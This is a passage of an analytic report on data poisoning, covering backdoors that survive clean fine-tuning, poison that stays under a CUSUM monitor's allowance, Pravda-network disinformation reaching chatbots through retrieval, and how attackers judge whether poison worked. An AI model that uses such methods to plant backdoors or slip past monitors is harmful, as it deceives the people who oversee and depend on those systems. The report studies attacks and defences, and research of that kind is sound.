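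P-Trojan works by choosing a trigger for which the backdoor and the clean task change the model in similar ways. Let G_c be the gradient of the loss on the clean task, the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and G_b the gradient of the loss on the backdoor. In simplified form, a step of clean training changes the weights by −η G_c, and so changes the backdoor's loss by about

−η (G_b · G_c)

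Clean training strengthens the backdoor when the two gradients point in similar directions, because their product is then positive and training lowers both losses, and weakens it when they point in opposite directions. The cosine of the angle between the gradients measures their similarity, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In one test on film reviews, an ordinary trigger had a similarity of 0.20, and clean fine-tuning cut its success rate from 100% to 70%. The P-Trojan trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

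This formula is only a rough guide, since the ordinary trigger weakened despite a positive similarity. It describes one small training step, and the gradients change as training goes on. Still, it helps explain the study's finding that methods designed to prevent forgetting also tend to preserve the backdoor. A model that stays good at the original task is likely to keep the behaviour that the attacker tied to that task.

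P-Trojan needs much more access than the boiling-frog attack. The attacker has to have the model, calculate its gradients, train the backdoor into it and then persuade someone to use the altered model. A compromised supplier could do this, but not an enemy who can only sail past a sensor.

How long a backdoor lasts may also depend on the type of model. *BadGCL* (2026) compared several backdoors in systems that continually learn from graphs, which are data that describe connections such as links between users. P-Trojan clearly damaged the model's accuracy on earlier tasks, which could alert the owner. The paper's own attack used a trigger suited to this kind of learning and kept accuracy consistently high on old and new tasks. An attacker may therefore need to know what kind of model the target uses to make a backdoor last.

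### Delaying updates and filtering data

The simplest defence is to delay learning from new data. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing the data for a period such as 24 hours and using it to estimate the detector's false-alarm rate. As poison shifts the detector's centre, clean points on the side it moves away from begin to fall outside the radius and trigger false alarms. The attacker cannot prevent this without controlling the clean traffic. If the false-alarm rate passes a limit, 0.5% in their tests, the owner stops the updates or loads an earlier safe state.

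This should work well against large shifts, including the self-locking kind. It is weaker against an attack that needs to move the centre by only 0.06 radii, because such a small shift pushes out few clean points. Delaying updates also helps little without a good check. The Abilene detector waited a week before each update and discarded the data it had flagged, but the boiling-frog attack still worked.

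Trust filtering means deciding which data should influence the model. *WAPP* tried seven signals, including whether a request succeeded, whether similar requests came from at least 50 internet addresses, and whether they were spread over at least 12 hours. On a test set in which about 10% of the training requests were malicious, using all seven raised a combined score for resistance to poisoning from 53% to 90%. The most useful signal allowed a special character in a field only if at least 90% of past entries contained it. An attacker who sent requests from 60 addresses over more than 12 hours met the address and time conditions but could not meet this one.

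The same rule made the firewall nearly unusable for some fields. With its default filters on, it blocked all test attacks on the username field even at 10% poison, but it also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames. On a field for written comments, it blocked every legitimate entry. A military filter that accepts only common patterns would have a similar weakness, since rare events are often the most important for a sensor to learn.

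Rubinstein and colleagues changed the detector's statistics instead of the data. Their detector measured variation around the median, the middle value, which a minority of extreme values cannot move very far. They report that poisoning had little effect on it and that it performed about as well as the original when there was no attack.

### Comparing new data with a frozen reference model

Most of these checks use data or models that the attacker may already have influenced. A frozen reference model avoids this. The owner trains it on trusted data, never updates it, and uses it to judge new data or the current state of the live model. For the shipping-lane detector, the owner could store the original centre c_ref and refuse any update that breaks the rule

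‖c − c_ref‖ ≤ L

The attacker can then never move the centre by more than L, no matter how long the attack lasts or how much of the traffic they control. If L = 0.5r, the detector will never accept a point more than 1.5r from the original centre. The limit also prevents self-locking when normal data cluster tightly around the reference, because those data stay inside the radius.

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) examines a more elaborate version for systems that learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. The defender runs new training data through a clean reference model and records how far each observation differs from the prediction. A cumulative test, CUSUM, then adds up small discrepancies that would not be suspicious on their own. In its standard form it is

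S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + e_t − k)

where e_t is the prediction error at time t and k is an allowance for normal error. The test raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h. Suppose that clean errors average 1.0 and the owner sets k = 1.2 and h = 10. Poison with an average error of 1.4 adds about 0.2 at each step and sets off the alarm after about 50 steps. Poison that averages 1.1 stays below the allowance, so the sum keeps returning to zero and the alarm may never sound.

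Attackers can exploit this allowance. In the same paper, the more strongly the attack was constrained to stay close to normal data, the less reliably the filter separated poisoned data from clean. Such a constraint presumably also limits the damage, so the reference model may be worth having even when it detects nothing.

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) found a similar blind spot in detectors that monitor simulated robots for gradual drift, with no poisoning involved. The detectors never caught drift below a certain level. At one level of drift, a one-legged hopping robot fell over after an average of 25 steps, while the detectors typically needed about 50 steps of data. An owner can hold back training data for as long as a test requires, but a moving vehicle may fail before the detector raises an alarm.

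A frozen reference also becomes outdated. If the Navy's mine-detecting drones encountered a type of mine that did not exist when the reference was trained, the reference could flag genuine images of it as readily as poisoned ones. The owner would then have to raise the limit, which would make it easier for poisoned images to pass, or have people examine the new images and build a new reference from those they trust. The second option is safer but loses some of the speed that made learning from live data attractive.

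## Continuous publication by the Pravda network

An enemy can corrupt a detector that learns from live data by feeding it slightly wrong data for long enough. Chatbots may be vulnerable in a similar way because they depend on the open web, where almost anyone can publish. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, has published millions of articles since 2022, and chatbots have repeated some of its false claims. Audits suggest that this happens mainly when chatbots search the web on topics that reliable outlets barely cover. No published audit shows that the articles changed a model's weights, and no public evidence connects them to an error in a military system.

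### Sites, languages and output

The network's first sites went online in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat. It traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea owned by the web developer Yevgeny Shevchenko.

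Many figures on the network's size come from *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard counted 150 domains aimed at 49 countries in dozens of languages. About 40 are in Russian and carry the names of Ukrainian cities and regions, while about 70 target Europe in languages including Irish and Finnish. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated the network's 2024 output at 3.6 million articles. *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA*, from the Portuguese technology site Pplware, gives newer NewsGuard figures of 370 sites and about six million articles in 2025.

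The network copies and translates other people's material instead of writing its own. Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, analysed the network's German site and found that 80% of its sources were channels on the messaging app Telegram. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the site published more than 800,000 articles in three years. That averages over 700 a day, but in June 2026 the rate was only about 100.

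### Do the operators want to reach AI models?

Few people visit the sites. According to NewsGuard, the main English one averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers each. The American Sunlight Project concluded from the huge output and tiny audience that the network was probably meant to influence AI models, a tactic it named "LLM grooming" (LLM means large language model).

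NewsGuard goes further and treats this aim as established. It quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. He told a meeting there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has spread some of Dougan's stories, but NewsGuard offers no evidence that he runs it or sets its goals.

A site without readers could also have more mundane explanations. Automatic translation is cheap, and a contractor justifying a budget can point to millions of articles whether or not anyone reads them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence for this kind of reason.

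Evidence of intent is much stronger for another Russian operator, the Social Design Agency, which is under US, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on 73 of the agency's internal documents. They set out plans to influence chatbots with false information about politicians and current events, including a project to build about 200,000 web pages for Germany. This makes it more plausible that TigerWeb also wants to reach AI models, but nobody has published comparable documents from TigerWeb.

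### Two routes for the same article

A false article can affect a chatbot's answer in two ways. A developer may collect it as training text, in which case it changes the weights from w to w′. The model then answers with probabilities

p(answer | question, w′)

Or the chatbot may find the article in a web search after a user asks something. The program puts the text of the pages it found into the model's input next to the question, and the weights stay as they were:

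p(answer | question, pages, w)

If the chatbot's owner blocks the article or the publisher deletes it, the article is no longer in "pages" and stops influencing later answers that way. Neither step undoes the change from w to w′.

The two routes also work at different speeds. An article can appear in search results soon after publication, but it can enter the weights only when a developer trains a model on newly collected text. Because the news keeps changing, anyone who wants to influence answers about current events through search has to keep publishing. For training, an old article works as well as a new one if it is still online when the developer collects text.

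Press reports often confuse retrieval with training. NewsGuard writes that the network infiltrates the "retrieved data" of chatbots, though it also discusses training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presents the same findings as proof that the articles "made their way into the bots' training data", which NewsGuard's test could not show. A link to a Pravda article is good evidence that the chatbot retrieved it, but a false answer without a link could come from either retrieval or training.

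A rough calculation suggests how much of a model's training text the network might supply. Suppose that each of the 3.6 million articles from 2024 has 500 tokens and that a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens. If every article got in, the share would be

3.6 million × 500 / 15 trillion = 0.012%

In the study by Graf and colleagues on planting company preferences, only 5.5% of web pages passed the quality filters. At that rate, the network's share drops to about 0.0007%. The poison in the study made up 0.1% of the tokens, and post-training removed most of its effect in the larger models. The network therefore seems unlikely to have given commercial models a general pro-Russian slant.

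A specific invented event is different because the only articles about it may come from the Pravda network and its sources, in which case nearly all the text a model receives about it will be false. This matters because, in the example of the relabelled Warriors, the model's answer depended on the proportion of false labels among similar pictures, not among all pictures. The experiment that planted a backdoor with 250 documents does not show how many articles it would take to make a model repeat an invented story, because the backdoor's trigger was a rare string that no other text contradicted.

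### NewsGuard's audit

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, on 15 false claims that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The testers used three prompts for each claim: one that was neutral, one that assumed the claim was true, and one that tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. This gave 45 answers per chatbot and 450 in total.

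The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of answers, refuted it in 48.22% and gave no useful response in 18.22%. Ukraine's president had not banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and the app had never been available in Ukraine. When the testers asked why he had banned it, six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for the ban as if it were real.

Only 56 answers linked to Pravda articles, and some of those refuted the claim, so more than 95 of the 151 false answers had no Pravda link. Some of these came from the two chatbots that never cite sources. In other cases the chatbot may have found the claim on another site, learned it in training or repeated what a misleading question implied. Two of the three kinds of prompt pushed the chatbot towards the false claim, and NewsGuard published only a combined rate. The 33% is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary users would see,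 and much of it may be unrelated to the Pravda network.

### Manipulation or missing sources?

Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate of support for false claims in April 2025. They gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts, each run four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda links appeared in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the links to support the claim.

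The researchers attribute the links to data voids, topics with little reliable coverage. Five of their prompts came from NewsGuard, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, for example about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. The other three dealt with well-known claims that major outlets had refuted. If the network had groomed the chatbots, they argue, its links should appear in answers to all kinds of prompts. But of the 34 answers with links, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts, 20 from the obscure ones, and none from those about well-known claims.

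Other results fit this pattern. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) examined 300 answers from four chatbots on broad subjects such as peace talks, NATO and refugees. Although 18% of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, they contained only two links to the Pravda network. In NDR's test, chatbots named Pravda as a source for two of 30 questions.

Data voids are a strong explanation for where the network's articles get through, but a weaker argument against manipulation. A search engine that has good pages on a topic will usually rank them above an obscure copy of a Telegram post, so even a successful campaign would show up mostly where good pages are missing. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could aim at such gaps, but doubt that this one does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. That is a reasonable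 point about the operators' intentions, but those intentions don't change how an article misleads a chatbot that retrieves it.

The 416 answers also provide less information than 416 independent answers would, because three of the four chatbots changed their answer only 3–4% of the time when asked the same question again. Nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot, and another search product might have produced a different pattern.

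To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask the same questions with the network's pages available and then with them removed. An audit published in October 2026 came close to doing this.

### The audits of 2026

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers Kremlin-aligned sites in general, not only Pravda. The researchers looked for topics that these sites promoted and mainstream outlets hardly mentioned, then asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them. When a claim was contested or false, Claude repeated it in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%.

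These figures include answers that attributed the claim to Russia or warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers on such claims. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%. One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Mistral answered it eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

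The GDI team then gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers, and with it they appeared for only one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from excluding the sites, but the result suggests that the claims also reached the model through other pages.

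Blocking a page ends that page's influence, but a chatbot can still find the claim on other pages that repeat it. This is a particular problem with the Pravda network because its articles are copies. NewsGuard points out that a chatbot that blocked every Pravda domain could still pick up the same stories from the original sources, and that the network keeps adding domains. Hershkovitz adds that the network's material has reached several language editions of Wikipedia, which few developers would want to exclude.

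| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers | Repeated the false claim | Linked to Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims from Pravda sites | 450 | 34% | 12% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Mostly obscure claims from Pravda sites | 416 | 5% | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Broad topics about the war | 300 | Not measured | Two links in total |
| GDI | Claims with little mainstream coverage | 256 | 70–71%, including 20–34% as fact | Not reported separately |

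The rates are not directly comparable because the teams tested different models and scored answers differently. NewsGuard's January 2026 follow-up, in which chatbots repeated false claims half the time, is also not directly comparable with its earlier test, in which the rate was 33%. The follow-up used five claims and the earlier test used 15, so a few harder claims could account for the difference, which Pplware presents as a rise.

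Language may matter for the same reason as topic. Journalists at France 24 asked Copilot whether a Dane had died in an attack on a flight school in Kryvyi Rih, Ukraine. Copilot correctly called the story false in English and French, but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian, which have fewer fact-checking articles to find. Maristany de las Casas found little difference between languages, but tested only English, Spanish, French, German and Italian.

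Another audit examined the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outlet outside the network. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), the British think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models and found that about one in six supported or amplified the outlet's claims. Demos calls the method "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while answering.

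Only one of the 2026 tests isolates what the models' weights contain. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language put 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives to 60 models in three languages. The models had to answer without web search, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). Claude models did best, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. The test does not show whether a poor score comes from Pravda articles, from the state media they copy or from the way a developer trained its model to handle loaded questions. Attributing poor scores to the network would require comparing models trained with and without its articles, which none of these audits did.

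Filters can help with claims that somebody has already identified, but they would miss new ones. NewsGuard reports in *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* that adding two of its datasets to commercial models "completely eliminated" false answers about a set of Russian claims. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in such data, and the test presumably used claims it had already catalogued.

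### What the operators can observe

The network's operators can check their results on public chatbots as easily as the auditors did. They can ask about a story before and after publishing it, compare answers across languages and look for links to their own sites. They could also use their sites' visitor statistics to see how many readers come from chatbots, and publish more of whatever chatbots link to. 24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports that Claude alone supplied nearly 10% of the referrals to News Pravda, one of the network's sites, in the last quarter of 2025.

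This feedback mostly concerns retrieval. A site's records may show that a developer's program downloaded an article, but not whether the article passed the filters or affected the model's weights. Questioning a model with web search switched off would show which claims it repeats, but not where it learned them.

The network's operators cannot get feedback from a closed military system by questioning it, and their visitor statistics will not record its use of their pages if it works from stored copies. At best, they can test the public version of the same commercial model and guess how closely the military version resembles it.

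### Commercial models and open sources in defence

ExecutiveGov links the Pravda network to defence because GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform, offers commercial language models. More than 1.3 million personnel used the platform within five months, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, anything the network has put into the weights of the commercial models would probably also be in the military versions. Retrieval is a risk only where the military version can search the open web or a collection of documents gathered from it.

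Decision-support systems, which combine information to help commanders choose targets or plan operations, may be more exposed. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that these systems generally work better with more data, so armed forces have a reason to mix classified intelligence with commercial and open-source material. The US military has used one such system, Maven, for targeting decisions in the war with Iran. The article warns that enemies will attack this data as well as bases and ships, but gives no example of a Pravda story reaching such a system.

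Adding sources protects an analyst only if the sources are independent. Suppose that each of five outlets has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a particular event. If they work independently, the chance that all five are wrong is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

The Pravda network consists of hundreds of sites that look separate but share their sources, so a program that counts matching reports could badly overrate the evidence. If five sources each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000 when they report independently, but 10% when four of them copy the fifth.

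### The Chinese ship

One widely reported incident shows how far an AI error can spread inside a military. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran.

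An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false".

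Nobody has shown that poisoning contributed to this. CNN's sources described a mistake by the chatbot, and one of them said that similar "hallucinations", or confident fabrications, had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying or which AI tool the analyst used. Without knowing the tool, outsiders cannot examine its training data or the documents it retrieved.

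Accounts also differ on how the data were combined. The Indian Express says the analyst gave the chatbot a mixture of classified signals intelligence and open-source information, while Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* says the chatbot combined them itself. The second version would mean that the chatbot had access to both kinds of data, an arrangement Homeland Security News Wire raises concerns about.

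The officials caught the error because the original intelligence did not support the report. The same check might fail against poisoned retrieval. If a chatbot had taken the false claim about the cargo from a planted article, an official who followed the reference would have found the same claim there, and perhaps in several other documents.

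## What an attacker can know about a model it cannot inspect

The Pravda network's operators can question public chatbots to see whether the answers repeat the network's stories. A state that poisons an enemy's target-recognition system usually can't test the system this way, and may have to judge the result from how the enemy's forces behave. Laboratory research is of limited help, because the best predictions of whether an attack will work require information that usually only the model's owner has.

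### Five unknowns

An attacker who can't inspect the target model faces five questions:

1. Did the owner collect the poisoned data? A website's records may show a visit from the owner's program, but an attacker who parks patched vehicles where drones might photograph them gets no such record.
2. Did the data survive filtering? Quality filters can discard most web pages, and a military owner would hardly publish a list of what it kept.
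3. Did the model learn the intended behaviour? In the TNO experiment, the smallest patch worked far better on one detector than on the other.
4. Is the behaviour still present in the version now in use? Later training may have weakened it, or the owner may have switched to another model.
5. Has the owner discovered the poison? An owner who has may repair the model quietly, or leave it in place to mislead the attacker.

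Suppose that each of the first four steps has a 70% chance of going the attacker's way, provided the earlier ones did. The chance that working poison is in the fielded system is then

0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

Even if each step of an attack looks promising, the attack as a whole will probably fail. This is a problem for a commander, who may also have legal duties that depend on foreseeing the attack's effects.

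Trying the attack on a substitute model mainly helps an attacker predict what the target will learn, and even that prediction can be wrong. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) distinguishes the success rate attackers see on their own model from the effect on the victim's. In one of its tests, of evasion rather than poisoning, nearly every attack succeeded on the attacker's model when that model was a smaller network than the target. An attacker can't tell from a success rate near 100% which attempts would also work on the real target.

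### What an average success rate hides

Even an attacker who knows almost everything about the target can't rely on published averages. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied attacks that try to make a model assign a specific wrong label to a specific picture. Their attacker knows the training data, the network's design and the training method, and slightly alters 1% of the training images without changing their labels. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes.

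The team tried to get each of 100 pictures of planes misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and ran each of these 900 attacks eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time. Someone who knew only the average would expect any given attack to work about four times in five, and would be badly wrong about three-quarters of them.

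A researcher can report an average across targets, but a military attacker usually wants to hide a specific vehicle and can't choose an easier one.

### Predicting which attacks will work

Xu and colleagues tested four measures that predict difficulty without carrying out an attack. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) rests on the idea that pictures which clean models often misclassify are easier to poison. It requires training M clean models from different random starting points, for N passes through the data each, and counting how often they label the picture correctly:

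EPA = (1/MN) Σ_m Σ_n 1[f_mn(x) = y]

Here f_mn(x) is the label that model m gives picture x after pass n, y is the true label, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. With 100 models and 40 passes, as in the CIFAR-10 tests, the score averages 4,000 predictions. The dominant prediction score (DPS) counts how often the models gave their most common label, right or wrong, so it doesn't require the true label.

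The other two measures take into account which wrong label the attacker wants. Poisoning distance is the smallest single step that changes a clean model enough to produce that label:

δ = min { η > 0 : f(x; w − ηg) = y_p }

where w are the clean weights, y_p is the wanted label and g is the gradient of the loss for that label. The budget bound τ is a theoretical minimum for the share of the training data that an attacker would have to poison to reach the altered weights.

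EPA distinguished well between the pictures that were easiest and hardest to attack. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 plane pictures with the highest EPA and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. Adding more poison did not close the gap. In one test, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased success on the hardest pictures only from 64% to 73%, while attacks on the easiest still succeeded 70% of the time with a share of 0.1%.

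The forecast is much weaker for an ordinary picture. Across 200 randomly chosen pictures from one class, the correlation between EPA and success was −0.144 for one attack method and −0.511 for another, so EPA accounted for about 2% and 26% of the variation. For DPS the correlations were −0.095 and −0.390. The team calls DPS a reliable substitute for EPA because the correlations are consistently negative, which seems to overstate the evidence. When the team compared the easiest and hardest wrong labels for each of the ten classes, δ and τ each ranked the two correctly in eight.

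EPA failed on TinyImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes and 500 training images in each. In one test, the attack succeeded on 66% of attempts against the highest-EPA pictures and 25% against the lowest, the reverse of what the theory predicts. The researchers mostly blame the small number of examples per class, which makes the models' predictions during training too erratic to be useful. Military image sets can have just as few, and the TNO team's averaged fewer than 500 images per class.

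### Who could calculate these measures

| Measure | What it requires | Would a foreign attacker have it? |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | Clean training data, training method, the picture's true label | The label, but probably not the rest |
| DPS | Clean training data, training method | Only if the owner used public data and methods |
| δ | A clean model's weights | Only if the model is public or stolen |
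| τ | A clean model's weights and the clean training data | Only with access to both |

All four also require the target picture. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows it in advance, but someone who wants to hide a tank doesn't know what angle the enemy's camera will photograph it from, or in what light.

The model's owner has everything listed in the table. On the team's equipment, calculating δ for all nine wrong labels took 1.3 seconds per picture and τ about 30 seconds, but EPA needs many full training runs. The owner can use the results to find the most vulnerable pictures and check them more carefully. This research therefore probably helps defenders more than foreign attackers, unless the target is built on public data or an open model.

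Querying the finished model would not be a good way to predict whether an attack will succeed either. In one test, the model was about equally confident in the correct label for two groups of pictures (0.9985 and 0.9999), yet attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the first group and 91% on the second.

An attacker watching from outside could also easily mistake a clean model's error for the effect of poison. Before comparing δ and τ, the team excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of picture and wrong label because the clean model already gave the answer the attacker wanted.

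These measures don't cover backdoors. The study leaves them out because their difficulty depends largely on the choice of trigger.

### Attacks prepared on another model

An attacker without the target's weights can prepare the poison on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) contrasts this approach with attacks that probe the target repeatedly and use each answer to improve. It suggests that attacks transfer fairly well because different kinds of model draw similar boundaries between classes. Xu and colleagues, however, note that targeted poisoning performs far worse when attackers have to use substitutes, so they gave their own attacker full knowledge.

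Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that poison made with one language model worked on others at rates from 6% to 96%, while a related effect from earlier work fell to nearly zero when the models came from different families. An attacker who tested only one substitute model could have seen almost any result in that range.

A closer match between the substitute and the target doesn't always help the attacker. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) compared ways of selecting poisoned samples for language models, including a method that scores each sample separately by its estimated influence on a given model. With that method, sets selected using the target's own scores always did worse than sets selected using another model's scores, so stealing the target model would not have improved the attack.

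Military authors disagree about how much an attacker would know in practice. In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a thesis for the US Marine Corps' staff college, Strom (2021) imagines an enemy who trains a vehicle recogniser on open-source images. Strom thinks it reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the training data, because companies publish so much about their methods. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) found in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the think tank RAND, that many attacks meant to hide objects from US military AI are infeasible, partly because they require too much knowledge.

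Strom's own simulations, which used very simple classifiers and artificial data, fit the RAND view better. In them, an attacker who knew only the general distribution of the training data was at a "considerable disadvantage" compared with one who had the data itself.

### The owner moves second

The poisoner also has to act before the model's developer does, and can't revise the poison afterwards. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about people who poison photographs of themselves. Two free tools, Fawkes and LowKey, alter a photograph too slightly for people to notice, so that a face-recognition model trained on the altered pictures should fail to recognise the person in unaltered ones. But once a company has copied a picture, the person can't change that copy, and the company can use it to train any later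 model, including with methods invented after the person posted it. Because the company keeps its model private, users "will have no idea" whether the attack worked.

In tests on photographs of celebrities, the tools raised a model's error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%. The researchers then tested two defences. In the first, the model's owner runs the public tool on other people's photographs and trains the model to treat altered and unaltered pictures of the same person alike, which reduced the error rate for users with altered photographs to that of the average user. The second was a separate program that detected altered pictures with 99.8% precision and recall, so it raised almost no false alarms and missed almost no altered pictures.

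The other response is to wait for better models. The first version of Fawkes worked only against the substitute model that its designers had used to develop it. An updated version fooled its own substitute completely and also worked on several established models, but it failed on newer ones. People who had used the first version could not protect themselves by switching to the second. When each version had altered half of a person's pictures, the model's error rate was only 6%.

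Later work on protecting artists' pictures from image generators supports the same conclusion. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reports that the most successful ways around the protections relied on techniques older than the protections. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, defeated six protection schemes with ordinary image-editing models and prompts as simple as "Denoise the image". They also tried to design protections that would withstand this method, and failed. Some of the six schemes are watermarks or defences against deepfakes and don't poison a model, but all of them depend on faint changes to a picture that its maker can't revise later.

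How much of this carries over to military systems depends on the attack. A state would keep its poisoning tool secret, so the enemy could not train a model on the tool's output, though it could still wait for better models. Better models may not help if the poison is a consistent pattern in the data rather than a faint disturbance designed to fool particular networks. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, one language-model backdoor got stronger as the models got larger. A denoising program would probably also leave a painted square on a tank alone, since the square is a real part of the scene.

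Someone who wants privacy has to defeat every face-recognition model for decades, whereas a military attacker may need an effect for only a few days. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that in evasion, unlike in poisoning, the defender has to commit to a defence first and the attacker can then adapt to it. An army that can repaint its vehicles every week may therefore prefer evasion to poisoned data it can't revise.

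### Counting missed vehicles

Once the system is in use, the attacker can try to infer the result from its mistakes. Suppose that a sound detector misses 10% of vehicles and a poisoned one misses 30%, and that the attacker can tell which of its vehicles the detector missed. Each miss multiplies the odds that the poison worked by 0.3/0.1 = 3. Each detection multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Taking natural logarithms turns these factors into amounts of evidence that add up, in units known as nats. If the poison did work, an encounter yields on average

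0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.154 nats

Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats, and therefore about 20 encounters.

This is only an average. The attacker needs to see at least six misses in 20 encounters to reach odds of 20 to 1, and a poisoned detector would produce that many only 58% of the time. Even odds are also a generous starting point, and if the attacker started from the 24% chance calculated earlier, they would need about 27 encounters.

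The bigger difficulty is that an attacker can rarely tell that the detector missed its vehicle, only that nobody fired at it. If the enemy fires at half of the vehicles it detects, a vehicle escapes fire 55% of the time when the detector is sound and 65% of the time when it isn't. Each encounter now yields only about 0.021 nats, so reaching 20 to 1 takes around 145 encounters.

The attacker also may not be able to apply evidence about one version of the detector to the next. If the owner updates the detector after every five encounters, the attacker gets about 0.77 nats of evidence on each version, which moves even odds only to about 2 to 1.

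An attacker gets no evidence of whether a backdoor is present until somebody shows the detector the trigger, because the detector treats unmarked vehicles normally. If the backdoor makes the detector miss 90% of marked vehicles, each marked vehicle yields about 1.76 nats of evidence, so testing two would normally be enough. But every test puts the trigger in front of the enemy's cameras, and the model's owner may work out what the missed vehicles had in common. Hershkovitz notes that dormant poison of this kind leaves defenders unsure whether their model is clean, and an attacker who hasn't tested the backdoor is similarly unsure whether the poisoning worked.

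### Assessing damage from a distance

Armed forces already face a similar problem with cyber operations. After an air strike, they assess the damage, often from overhead images. Acton (2017), in *Cyber Weapons and Precision-Guided Munitions*, expects this battle damage assessment to be harder after most precise cyberattacks. Many of their effects are temporary or reversible, so the attacker needs to monitor the target continuously. If the attack is supposed to stop a missile launch, the attacker might not know whether it worked until the enemy tries to launch. The US National Academies add that minute details of a system's configuration can change the outcome of a cyberattack.

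An attacker can sometimes tell from outside whether an attack has worked. Israel reportedly disabled Syrian air defences with a cyber weapon before it bombed a reactor in 2007, and Acton suggests that it may have checked the result by monitoring the radars' emissions. A poisoned recogniser gives off no comparable signal, because its cameras and computers run as before.

Designers can program cyber weapons to report back, which is an advantage over poisoned weights, which normally can't send anything. Hu and colleagues' backdoor is an exception because it makes a model run a program from the attacker's server, but it would work only on a system connected to that server.

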